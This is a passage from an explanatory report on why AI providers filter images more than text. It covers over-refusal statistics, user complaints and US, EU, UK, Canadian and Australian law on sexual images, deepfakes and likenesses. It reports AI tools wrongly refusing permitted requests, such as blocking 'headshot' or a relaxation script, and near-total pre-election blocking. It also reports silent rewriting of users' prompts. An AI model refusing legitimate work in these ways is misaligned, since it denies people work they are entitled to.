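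Wrongful refusals were less common for erotic content than across the outside testers' whole set. The chat model's refusals raised the share of wrongful refusals for erotic content from 8.8% to 11.6%, compared with 14.4% for the whole set. These figures describe a system from early 2025, and OpenAI has since changed its models and filters. Its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no comparable measure, so it isn't clear whether later improvements in safety led to more refusals of acceptable requests.

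Independent researchers have also tested image generators for over-blocking. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, audited five models with prompts about people in areas that can attract social stigma. They found that the models' behaviour didn't always match the companies' published guidelines, and that the models sometimes censored too much. *OVERT* (2025) introduces a larger test, with 4,600 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals and 1,785 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a generator that refused nothing would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

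Guard models can also flag a harmless picture because of the wording that accompanies it. Wang and colleagues paired harmless pictures with instructions that were harmless in themselves but often appear in attacks, such as a request to list the steps for an activity shown in the image. The 15 models flagged 46% of these pairs on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37%, while the two OmniGuard models flagged 2% and 3%, so this much over-blocking is avoidable. But OmniGuard also missed more than half of the harmful requests that combined text with an image.

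### What users complain about and how companies reply

Users report over-blocking of both text and images. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,123 Reddit posts about the moderation of creative work with AI tools and analysed a random 130 of them, along with 3,839 comments. The posts covered six tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Midjourney.

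Many complaints about images concerned single words. One DALL-E user found that it rejected "headshot" in a request for a portrait, presumably because the word can also refer to a shooting. Others said that requests for ordinary pictures of children had triggered filters against abuse. When another user asked for four pencil sketches of foxes, the filter blocked one, and ChatGPT couldn't explain why.

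Users also complained that the filters were inconsistent. Microsoft's Copilot, which used DALL-E, refused one user's request for a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married, but produced one of a wedding between Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book heroes.

With text, people complained more about stories and difficult subjects. Gemini refused to write a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps, on the grounds that it could be dangerous and was a job for a professional. One user argued that a medieval story would probably contain fighting and could still be good. Some people got the text they had asked for, but it was bland or relentlessly positive. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to how companies train their models, not to filters.

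The complaints can't show whether text or image filters err more often. People post on Reddit when something annoys them, and nobody knows how many requests succeeded for each one that led to a complaint. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, before many of the current models and filters existed. Some users praised the filters, and Gao and colleagues found that the tools generally blocked clearly malicious requests.

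Still, a company can easily underestimate the harm of wrong blocks if it looks only at refusal rates. One person who posted had received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using DALL-E. Another waited five months to get a suspended account back.

Companies mostly reply that mistakes are unavoidable. Anthropic warned of both false positives and false negatives in its help pages for Claude. DreamStudio, an image tool, told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. Gao and colleagues studied the policies of 14 tools. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not blocked pictures or text.

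The researchers recommend clearer rules and better appeals. A summary of the study by the University of Chicago adds that companies could use warnings instead of blocks where possible. A warning may be enough for a gory battle scene, but it would not protect the classmate in an edited photograph, because it would go to the person making the picture.

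## Laws on sexual images and on sexual writing

Legal risk is the third reason providers filter images more strictly than text. For sexual content, it explains more of the difference than classifier error does, because criminal law in the United States, the European Union and Britain treats many sexual pictures more harshly than written descriptions of the same scenes. But most of these laws protect children or identifiable adults, and few restrict explicit pictures of fictional adults, which providers also often block.

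### Pictures of children in American law

The American distinction goes back to New York v. Ferber, a 1982 Supreme Court case. Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookshop owner, had sold an undercover police officer two films of young boys masturbating. New York banned the sale of such films even if they weren't legally obscene. The Court rejected Ferber's argument that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

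The Court's main concern was how people make such films. Making one requires abusing a child, the film hurts the child again as it circulates, and the money from sales encourages more abuse. None of this applies to a novel, because an author can describe abuse without involving a child. The Court therefore confined the exception to works that "visually depict" sexual conduct by children, and said that written descriptions keep their protection unless they are obscene.

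Computer-generated pictures fit this reasoning poorly because they are visual but may involve no child. In 1996, Congress banned sexual images that "appear to be" of a minor. The government argued that such images might encourage abusers, that adults could use them to seduce children, and that prosecutors would soon be unable to prove that a picture showed a real child. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that a virtual image records no crime and its production has no victim, and that the government can't ban lawful speech just because it resembles unlawful speech.

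The challengers hadn't contested a separate ban on altering innocent photographs of real children to make them sexual, and the Court left it in place. It noted that such pictures affect real children and so are closer to the films in Ferber. An AI company therefore faces much more legal risk from a sexual image made from a real child's photograph than from one of a child who doesn't exist.

Congress responded in 2003 with two provisions. One covers computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer couldn't distinguish from images of a real child. It excludes drawings and cartoons, and defendants can often avoid conviction by proving that no real child was involved. The other covers obscene pictures of child sexual abuse in any form, including cartoons, and applies even if the child doesn't exist. Because obscenity has never had First Amendment protection, the obscenity provision largely avoids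 the objection in Ashcroft. Producing or distributing such pictures carries five to twenty years in prison.

Prosecutors used the obscenity provision against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man. They accuse him of making thousands of realistic images of young children with the image generator Stable Diffusion and sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on Stanley v. Georgia, a 1969 decision that lets people keep obscene material in their own homes. The judge left the charges of producing and distributing the images in place, and the government appealed the dismissal.

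Even if the dismissal stands, it would do little to protect a company that generates images for others. Stanley protects private possession at home, but a service that sends an obscene image to a user is distributing it. A company that didn't know about the image would still have a defence, because these offences require knowledge, but that defence weakens once staff know that ordinary prompts produce such images.

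American law also makes online providers report apparent child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. A large service that knowingly fails to report can face a fine of $850,000 for the first failure. The duty begins only when the provider knows about the material, and federal law doesn't require providers to search for it. The duty therefore doesn't by itself require an image filter, but a provider that uses one will find material it must then report.

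The definition of child pornography that applies to this duty covers only visual material, so a sexual story about an invented child doesn't trigger the duty. Messages can trigger it if they show an adult trying to entice a real child into sex.

### When writing is obscene

Sexual writing can be criminal in the United States, but prosecutors have to meet a harder test. Under Miller v. California (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

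- An average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
- It depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The test applies to both pictures and words. In Kaplan v. California, decided the same day, the Court held that a book without pictures could be obscene, although it gave books "a different and preferred place" among forms of expression. Prosecutions over text alone are rare but still happen. In 2021, a federal jury in Texas convicted Thomas Arthur, who ran a website of stories about child sexual abuse, and some of the charges concerned only the text.

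A photograph of a real child being abused is illegal regardless of the photographer's artistic purpose or community standards, while a novel about the same abuse is legal if it has serious value. This makes the law on photographs much easier to turn into a filter. A classifier can estimate whether a picture shows a naked child, but it can't apply the Miller obscenity test to a paragraph, because the test depends on the whole work, which may be a long novel, and on the standards of the relevant community, which may be in Texas or Vermont.

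AI providers face little legal risk in the United States for allowing explicit writing about adults. Ordinary bookshops sell romance novels with explicit sex scenes. The same is mostly true of explicit pictures of invented adults, since commercial pornography is legal when it isn't obscene. Obscenity law therefore can't explain why a provider would allow the writing and refuse the pictures.

### Fake intimate images in the United States

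The main federal law on sexual fakes of adults is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image online, whether real or generated. The Act defines a generated image, or "digital forgery", as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic one.

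This definition excludes prose and obvious cartoons. Posting a sexual story about a named colleague, or a crude drawing of her, doesn't break the Act, though other laws, such as those against harassment, may still apply. The Act applies to words mainly when someone threatens to publish an image, which is a separate crime.

Under the US Take It Down Act, publishing a fake intimate image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor carries up to three. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that harm resulted, and the Act exempts matters of public concern. The Act doesn't punish someone who generates a fake without publishing it, so a provider's filter often acts before the user has committed this federal crime.

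Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply.

The removal duty applies mainly to services that host what users post. X is such a service, but an image generator that sends each picture privately to one user probably isn't. A company that owns both, as X's owner does, has to remove pictures that its own model made. Blocking a picture before it appears is simpler than finding its copies afterwards, so the duty gives such a company a reason to filter even though it doesn't require a filter.

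### The European ban on undressing tools

On December 2, 2026, the European Union began to regulate tools that generate sexual images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, to ban certain systems that generate or alter realistic "images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. The ban applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular generation or alteration. The regulation also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

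The list doesn't include text. Someone could argue that "similar material" covers it, but the material must also be realistic, which the regulation's introduction defines as credibly depicting a person's face, voice or body. A written sex scene would be hard to fit into this definition. The ban on material showing children relies on an older EU directive, whose definitions also mainly cover visual depictions and live performances.

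A company breaches the ban if it sells a system intended to make such material, such as an undressing app. It also breaches the ban if it offers a general-purpose system that both produces the material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A chatbot that a determined expert occasionally tricks may comply, but Grok would probably have breached the ban in early January 2026, when simple prompts on X repeatedly produced such material.

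The regulation's introduction lists safeguards that a provider could use:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse
- guardrails on prompts and controls on outputs
- classifiers and filters
- limits on use and systems that detect abuse
- ways for people to report material and have the provider act on it

Providers don't need every item on the list, but their safeguards have to suit the system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. They also have to correct misuse that they observe or that people report. The state-of-the-art requirement could become stricter over time. If several large services showed that checking both prompts and images catches nearly all violations, a competitor with only a list of forbidden words would have trouble arguing that its safeguards are adequate.

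The ban is narrower than many providers' own rules. It doesn't cover nude pictures of people who aren't identifiable, cartoonish bodies, or realistic partial nudity that leaves intimate parts covered. It therefore wouldn't cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made, although it could cover those with transparent tape or exposed buttocks. It also allows editing the background of an existing intimate picture if the edit doesn't increase exposure or change the sexual activity.

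Consent is harder for a provider to verify. Under the regulation, a provider whose system is intended to make intimate pictures of real people should collect reliable evidence of each person's consent. A provider that can't tell whether the person in an uploaded photograph consented will find it easier to block every realistic nude edit, including legal ones.

The EU's AI Act places most of the responsibility on companies. Its rules on using a system apply to "deployers", a category that excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would be dealt with under national criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, making and then publicly sharing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

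A company that violates the AI Act's ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The EU's AI Office and national authorities enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

A regulator would fine a provider for inadequate safeguards, not for every missed picture. Still, a provider risks a large fine if it lets through too many fake nudes, but only an annoyed customer if it refuses a lawful painting of an invented nude. So even a provider whose safeguards already meet the legal standard may block more images to be safe.

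Enforcement has just begun. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of undressing apps. It also published draft guidelines, which are open for comment until January 8, 2027. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The ban may therefore affect large, identifiable companies sooner than small websites dedicated to undressing images.

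### British offences for users and for toolmakers

Since 1994, long before AI image generators, the law in England and Wales has treated an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning an image that appears to be a photograph, much like a real photograph. Prosecutors don't have to show that the child exists. A 2009 law also made it an offence to possess drawings and other images of children that don't look like photographs, if they are pornographic, grossly offensive and show specified sexual content.

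Britain therefore doesn't make the distinction in Ashcroft. A photorealistic sexual picture of an invented child is illegal in England without proof of obscenity, which American prosecutors would normally need. A global service can't rely on American free-speech law to allow such pictures.

Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. The image must appear to be a photograph or film, so prose and obvious drawings don't count. The offence doesn't require publication, unlike the one in the American Take It Down Act. It took effect on February 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*.

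Asking for such an image is a separate offence, whether or not anyone makes it. A written request can therefore be a crime, but only because it asks for an image. A public post asking Grok to remove a stranger's clothes seems to qualify, because the offence covers requests available to people generally. It is less clear whether a private prompt to a chatbot does, since the Act otherwise describes requests directed to a person, and software isn't a person. If the software produces the image, the user may have committed the creation offence instead.

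South Korea, like Britain, punishes people for creating sexual deepfakes of adults. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compares laws on these deepfakes and describes South Korea's as among the most comprehensive. Creating one there carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one carries up to three. Australian federal law punishes sending one with up to six years, or seven if the sender also made it.

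Since June 29, 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make or supply a program or service "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A program or service is covered if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing it for that use.

A general-purpose assistant that blocks nearly all such requests would probably not meet that description, though a service that advertises nudity and accepts photographs of strangers might. The company then has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent. The British prosecutor must first show what the tool was for, so an ordinary chatbot may never need this defence, even though its wording sounds stricter than the EU's "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

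The Act also exempts a web-hosting company that unknowingly stores a customer's undressing program, provided it removes the program promptly once it finds out. That exemption wouldn't protect a company that supplies its own model. Directors and managers can be personally liable if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance, which gives them a reason to be more cautious than the financial risk to the company alone would justify.

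It isn't yet clear how courts will interpret "all reasonable steps". The Home Office published its guidance for police on the new offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in mid-October. A provider would be wise to keep evidence of what it tested and how it responded to reports, because a low threshold alone is weak evidence that the filter works.

A separate provision of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, not yet in force in July 2026, will ban making, possessing or supplying tools designed to create sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The ban covers tools for making pseudo-photographs and prohibited drawings, but not tools for writing stories. It will apply throughout the United Kingdom, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

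### Restrictions without a real victim

One group of British offences covers sexual images of invented adults. Since November 6, 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess or publish pornographic images that explicitly and realistically show strangulation, sex between certain relatives, or adults pretending to be children under 16. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the people only have to appear real to a reasonable person. The government justifies the offences by arguing that such pornography may normalise harmful or illegal behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether an image depicts a particular person.

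Harm to a depicted person doesn't fully explain why these offences treat photorealistic images differently from cartoons and text. A photorealistic generated picture of sex between an invented brother and sister can be illegal, but the offences don't cover a cartoon or story about the same scene. OpenAI's engineers had trouble keeping incest out of their planned text-only adult mode. If the mode had also allowed photorealistic pictures, the same failure could have produced images that British users couldn't legally keep.

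British age-check rules are also stricter for images than for text. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography to use highly effective age checks to keep children out, but it excludes content that consists only of text. This would be a sensible legal reason to launch written erotica before explicit images, although OpenAI hasn't cited it for its adult mode.

Written pornography can be illegal in Britain under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which covers material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers, with a defence for work that serves the public good. In a well-known case, prosecutors charged a man over an online story about the rape and murder of the members of a pop group, but dropped the case in 2009. The story was extremely violent and named real women, so the dropped case suggests that ordinary erotic fiction carries little risk. Possessing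 a written guide to abusing children has been a crime since 2015.

### What British platforms must do

British regulators treat hosts separately from users and toolmakers. The 2026 Act requires companies to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a report and stop people from uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The duty to prevent future uploads goes beyond the American requirement.

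The government has also moved to make creating and requesting intimate fakes "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain that platforms must then take measures to stop users from encountering such material, rather than wait for complaints. This is more than the law requires for other illegal content.

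Ofcom has strengthened its codes of practice, which set out how services can meet their legal duties. It published a consultation, *Online Safety* (2025), and then a statement of new measures in September 2026. One proposal in the consultation was hash matching, in which a service compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known abusive images. It suits pictures because copies of a file stay recognisable. Hash matching can stop a fake nude from spreading but can't catch one that a model has just generated, so a provider still needs a classifier for new pictures.

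The distinction between a platform and a chatbot may matter less in future. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the government could extend the existing duties on social networks and search engines to providers of "AI services". Those duties concern illegal content in general, so extending them could affect both the text and the images a chatbot generates.

Ministers are also considering abuse in which the picture is harmless. A call for evidence that opened on December 2, 2026, covers people who repost an ordinary photograph of a woman with sexualised or degrading comments, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026). An image filter would not flag the photograph. To act on this behaviour, the government would have to regulate what people write about a picture.

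### Countries where a story can be criminal

Canada and Australia don't follow Ferber's distinction. In Canada, the Criminal Code's definition of child sexual abuse material includes writing that advocates or counsels illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. It also includes writing whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. Both categories include writing about fictional children.

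In R. v. Sharpe (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possessing child pornography but made an exception for written or visual material that people create alone and keep only for their own use. The law also provides a defence for work that has a legitimate purpose, such as art or education, and poses no undue risk of harm to children. In 2020, a Quebec judge acquitted Yvan Godbout, a horror novelist whose book included the rape of a child, and ruled that the provision on descriptive writing was unconstitutional.

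Sharpe's exception wouldn't obviously cover a story from a chatbot. The exception protects people who write something alone and keep it to themselves, whereas a company's model would have written most of the story and sent it to the user. The Godbout decision comes from one province's trial court, so a global provider can't safely assume the whole Canadian rule no longer applies.

Australia's federal Criminal Code covers material that "describes" a person under 18 in a sexual context, as well as material that depicts one. Either kind is illegal only if reasonable people would find it offensive in all the circumstances. Courts consider its literary, artistic or educational merit, which protects many serious books. Using the internet to access or send this illegal material carries up to 15 years in prison.

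The table compares how the criminal law treats sexual material about an invented child.

| | Photorealistic picture | Drawing | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Illegal if obscene; a broader ban is constitutionally doubtful | Illegal if obscene | Illegal to distribute if obscene |
| England and Wales | Illegal if indecent | Illegal to possess if it meets the 2009 test | No specific ban on fiction, but obscenity law applies |
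| Canada | Illegal, subject to defences | Illegal, subject to defences | Illegal in some cases, subject to defences and doubts about constitutionality |
| Australia | Illegal if offensive to reasonable people | Illegal if offensive to reasonable people | Illegal if offensive to reasonable people |

A global provider should therefore not assume that writing about child abuse is safe just because American law protects much of it. It could set different rules for each country, but a user's location can be hard to verify, and a user in Ohio can easily send a generated story to Sydney. A single ban on sexual content involving minors in every medium is simpler. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec had such a ban, which treated pictures and words alike even though this is the area where American law distinguishes most clearly between them.

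These laws still allow writing that mentions abuse without sexualising it. A survivor's memoir or a crime novel has serious value in all four countries, and a filter that blocks every mention of abuse would block much more than the law requires.

### What the law requires and what companies choose

The law requires providers to treat some pictures differently from words. In the EU, they need adequate safeguards against realistic sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented, but there is no equivalent ban on tools that write sexual stories about them. Britain's offence for toolmakers has a similar effect on the services it covers. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires hosts to remove fake intimate images on request, but not erotic prose. Almost everywhere, laws on sexual material involving children are stricter and easier to apply for pictures than for text, although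 providers also need to be careful with text in Canada and Australia.

These duties don't set a numerical threshold, and regulators will look at whether the safeguards work. A provider could comply with a good classifier and a moderate threshold, or with a weaker classifier and a threshold so low that it also blocks images of people in beachwear.

The law encourages companies to filter images more strictly than it requires, because an image's legality can depend on facts that a filter often can't establish. A realistic nude edit may be legal if the woman in the photograph consented, and a generated nude may be legal if the person shown looks 19 but not if she looks 17. A sex scene between siblings may be legal to publish as a drawing but illegal as a photorealistic picture. A company can avoid many of these judgments by refusing all photorealistic nudity. It loses some customers but takes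 on almost no legal risk, whereas allowing an illegal image can lead to a fine or a prosecution.

This reasoning is strongest for edits of uploaded photographs, which usually show a real person. It is weaker for pictures generated from text alone, where the provider could reduce the remaining risk by making invented characters clearly adult and checking for accidental resemblance to real people. Some countries require age checks for services that offer explicit pictures, which would add expense but does not mean every service must refuse to make them.

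None of these laws requires a general-purpose service to refuse an explicit drawing of two invented adults while writing the same scene in prose, so that difference is the company's choice. The company may have good commercial reasons for it, such as the concerns of investors or app stores, but it can't attribute the refusal to the law on child abuse or non-consensual images. The same applies to refusing images of ordinary kisses, fashion photographs and most painted nudes, which are rated Safe or Low under Microsoft's definitions.

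## Legal risk from likenesses and from chatbot text

The laws on intimate images don't cover most pictures of real people, but a generated picture of a real chef advertising frying pans or standing in a kitchen full of rats can still lead to a lawsuit. The American legal claims available in such cases are older than the intimate-image laws, and they cover words as well as pictures. Some of the most serious suits against AI companies concern what their chatbots wrote.

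### What a person can sue over

Someone who objects to a non-sexual picture has four main claims in the United States. The details vary by state.

| Claim | What the person must show, roughly | Example in words |
|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity | Someone used their identity without permission, usually for commercial gain | An advert that uses the chef's name |
| Privacy (false light) | Someone spread a false and highly offensive impression of them | A made-up memoir |
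| False endorsement | Customers are likely to think they approve of a product | An invented testimonial |
| Defamation | Someone at fault told others a false fact that damages their reputation | A false report of a failed hygiene inspection |

The frying-pan picture could support the first and third claims, and the rats could support the second and fourth. Some states reject false-light claims. In defamation cases, public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. This rule dates from a 1964 Supreme Court decision.

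Realism matters in some right-of-publicity cases. In 2001, California's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, because the drawing was a literal likeness that added little creatively. An artist who turns a celebrity into something new has a stronger defence, so a caricature is legally safer than a picture that could pass for a photograph.

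The obvious defendant is whoever publishes the picture. A provider that only delivers it to the user who asked for it is harder to sue. That user knows the scene is invented, so the provider hasn't deceived anyone, and a private picture doesn't advertise anything.

### New rights in a face and voice

Newer laws focus on likeness, so they treat pictures and recordings differently from text. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection of names and likenesses. It also allows suits against companies that supply a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. This might cover an app that clones one singer's voice, but probably not a general image generator, which people mostly use for other things.

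The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove AI deepfakes that the person shown hadn't licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). A few senators had free speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*).

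Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The 2025 version covered only highly realistic replicas and made exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. Like Tennessee's law, it targeted tools made mainly for unauthorised replicas, so that provision would have posed little legal risk to a general-purpose provider.

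In 2025, Denmark's government proposed using copyright law instead. The proposal would let people object when someone shares a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. It would still allow satire and parody. The government planned for the rules to take effect on March 31, 2026.

These measures give a provider some reason to be more careful with faces and voices than with prose, since none of them gives a politician a right to stop someone writing a speech in the politician's style. But the main duties fall on people who share fakes, platforms that host them and companies that sell specialised tools.

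### Election deepfakes in court

By 2025, more than two dozen American states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Some require a label, while others ban deceptive material for a period before the vote. California passed two of the broadest in 2024, and a federal judge struck down both in August 2025.

The case arose from a fake campaign advert by Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice says she is "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal, and Kohls sued once the laws passed.

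One law banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive pictures, video or audio of candidates near an election. It allowed satire only with a prominent label, which Kohls said would have filled his whole screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and later held that it violated the First Amendment. He thought voters could answer false speech with more speech.

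The other law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That ruling helps a social network that hosts a fake, but it doesn't decide whether the company whose model made the fake is also protected.

A provider can still refuse to make the Harris video. The First Amendment limits what the government can ban, and a private company may set stricter rules than any state could. So the rulings weaken the argument that election law requires providers to block political fakes, but they don't give users a right to have them made.

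### Blocking politicians before the 2024 election

OpenAI originally tried to stop its DALL·E models from producing any picture of a public figure. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) tested how well this worked, and also tested the filters of Stability AI and StarryAI.

The researchers took 200 headlines about eight American politicians, adapted from news sites of high and low quality. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn each headline into a description of a photograph and then reword each description, which made 400 prompts. They sent all 400 to each service every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024.

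OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 15% and StarryAI blocked none. When OpenAI or Stability AI blocked a prompt, the other blocked it only about 10% of the time. Random blocking at the same rates would have made that figure about 16%, so their agreement was no better than chance.

OpenAI's low blocking rate is misleading because the company also rewrote the prompts. Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1% still did after rewriting. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for an energetic "Caucasian male politician". The user still got a picture, but it probably didn't show Walz. Small changes in wording also made a large difference to whether OpenAI blocked a prompt. When it blocked one version, it blocked the slightly reworded version only a quarter of the time.

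Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its blocking rate jumped to about 64%. The stricter filtering lasted until two weeks after the election. During that period, the company blocked 96% of prompts about the four candidates on the presidential tickets, compared with 31.5% of those about the other politicians. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in its written policy.

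It is reasonable to tighten a filter just before a vote, because a fake that gets through two days before an election leaves little time for corrections and so does more harm than it would in August. However, Stability AI was now blocking nearly everything about the candidates, from scandals to ordinary rallies, and the harm from a rally picture hardly depends on the date. The company may have been protecting its reputation as much as the voters.

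OpenAI's image service blocked one prompt in every week of the study, even though the company's own GPT-4o had written it. The prompt described Harris "confidently staging a coup against Joe Biden" and was based on a headline from the conservative outlet Newsmax.

### From an opt-out to the present rule

In March 2025, OpenAI stopped trying to block images of all public figures and introduced the opt-out list described earlier. GPT-4o's image generator could depict adult public figures who weren't on the list, with the same limits on violent, hateful and sexual content that applied to images of other real people. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. It said the change could help with education, history, satire and political speech.

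In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can be hard to separate. Competition may also have influenced the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* points out that xAI's Grok had almost no restrictions on images and that AI companies faced political pressure to moderate less. The change is hard to attribute to the law, because Tennessee had recently strengthened likeness rights.

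OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (updated July 2025) banned users from editing pictures of any real person without explicit consent. A user could therefore ask for a new picture of a senator from a written prompt but not alter the senator's photograph, even if the two results looked much the same.

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, let users depict living people only if those people had opted in. The company strengthened this protection in October after the actor Bryan Cranston complained about fakes of himself. Historical figures had weaker protection. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI said free speech mattered but families should ultimately control how a likeness is used (Fortune, 2025). In response, it let estates ask it not to allow a dead person's likeness (MacRumors, *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections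 Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*, 2025). OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbids using someone's likeness, "including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". It also bans defamation and impersonation in any medium. The policy doesn't mention public figures or an opt-out, so it isn't clear what role the 2025 opt-out list still has.

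Taken literally, the rule permits a cartoon of a president and forbids a convincing fake photograph. The safety documents for OpenAI's image models fit this reading. Since April 2026, OpenAI has listed political deepfakes of real people among the pictures that break its policies. In the September document, it also lists "religious satire" among the things to guard against, alongside fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. OpenAI had given satire as one of its reasons for relaxing the rules in 2025.

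The filters don't always enforce these limits. Soon after Images 2.0 came out, a journalist quoted by the AI Incident Database used it to make pictures of the FBI taking Musk away and of American politicians in Nazi regalia. The journalist found that the most realistic fakes mostly showed no people, so a rule on likenesses would miss most of them however well the filter worked.

OpenAI treats text and images alike in political campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids users to create campaign messages at scale, whether "written, audio, or visual". A campaign may ask for help with a speech that a person will deliver, but it can't generate fake endorsements or personalised emails to voters. The risk comes from volume and deception, which are at least as easy to achieve with text as with images.

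### A mock speech and a fake photograph

Suppose a finance minister keeps introducing new taxes. One satirist asks a chatbot for a speech in which the minister announces a tax on umbrellas. Another asks for a photorealistic picture of the minister confiscating umbrellas at a bus stop. Both requests make the same point about the same invented policy.

American defamation law would probably protect an obvious parody of a public figure, whether it is text or a picture. In Hustler v. Falwell (1988), the Supreme Court ruled for a pornographic magazine that had published a fake interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. The jury had found that nobody could reasonably take it as fact. The piece was mostly text, but the same reasoning applies to a picture.

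The Warren experiment described earlier gives little support to the argument a provider might make that people believe pictures more readily, but it presented the invented scandal as news rather than as satire. Satire depends on the audience noticing the joke, which is easier in text because the joke usually runs through the whole speech. A reader who sees only two sentences about the rain tax will probably still get it. A picture may depend on its caption, which disappears when someone saves the file and posts it again. Musk's repost of the Harris video shows how easily this happens.

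This justifies some extra caution, but only for pictures that a stranger could mistake for a record of a real event. The umbrella picture is fairly safe because it is absurd. A picture of the minister accepting an envelope of cash is riskier, because corrupt ministers exist and nothing in the picture signals a joke. A serious-sounding transcript in which the minister confesses to taking bribes is risky for the same reasons, so a provider that refuses to generate the envelope picture should hesitate over the transcript too.

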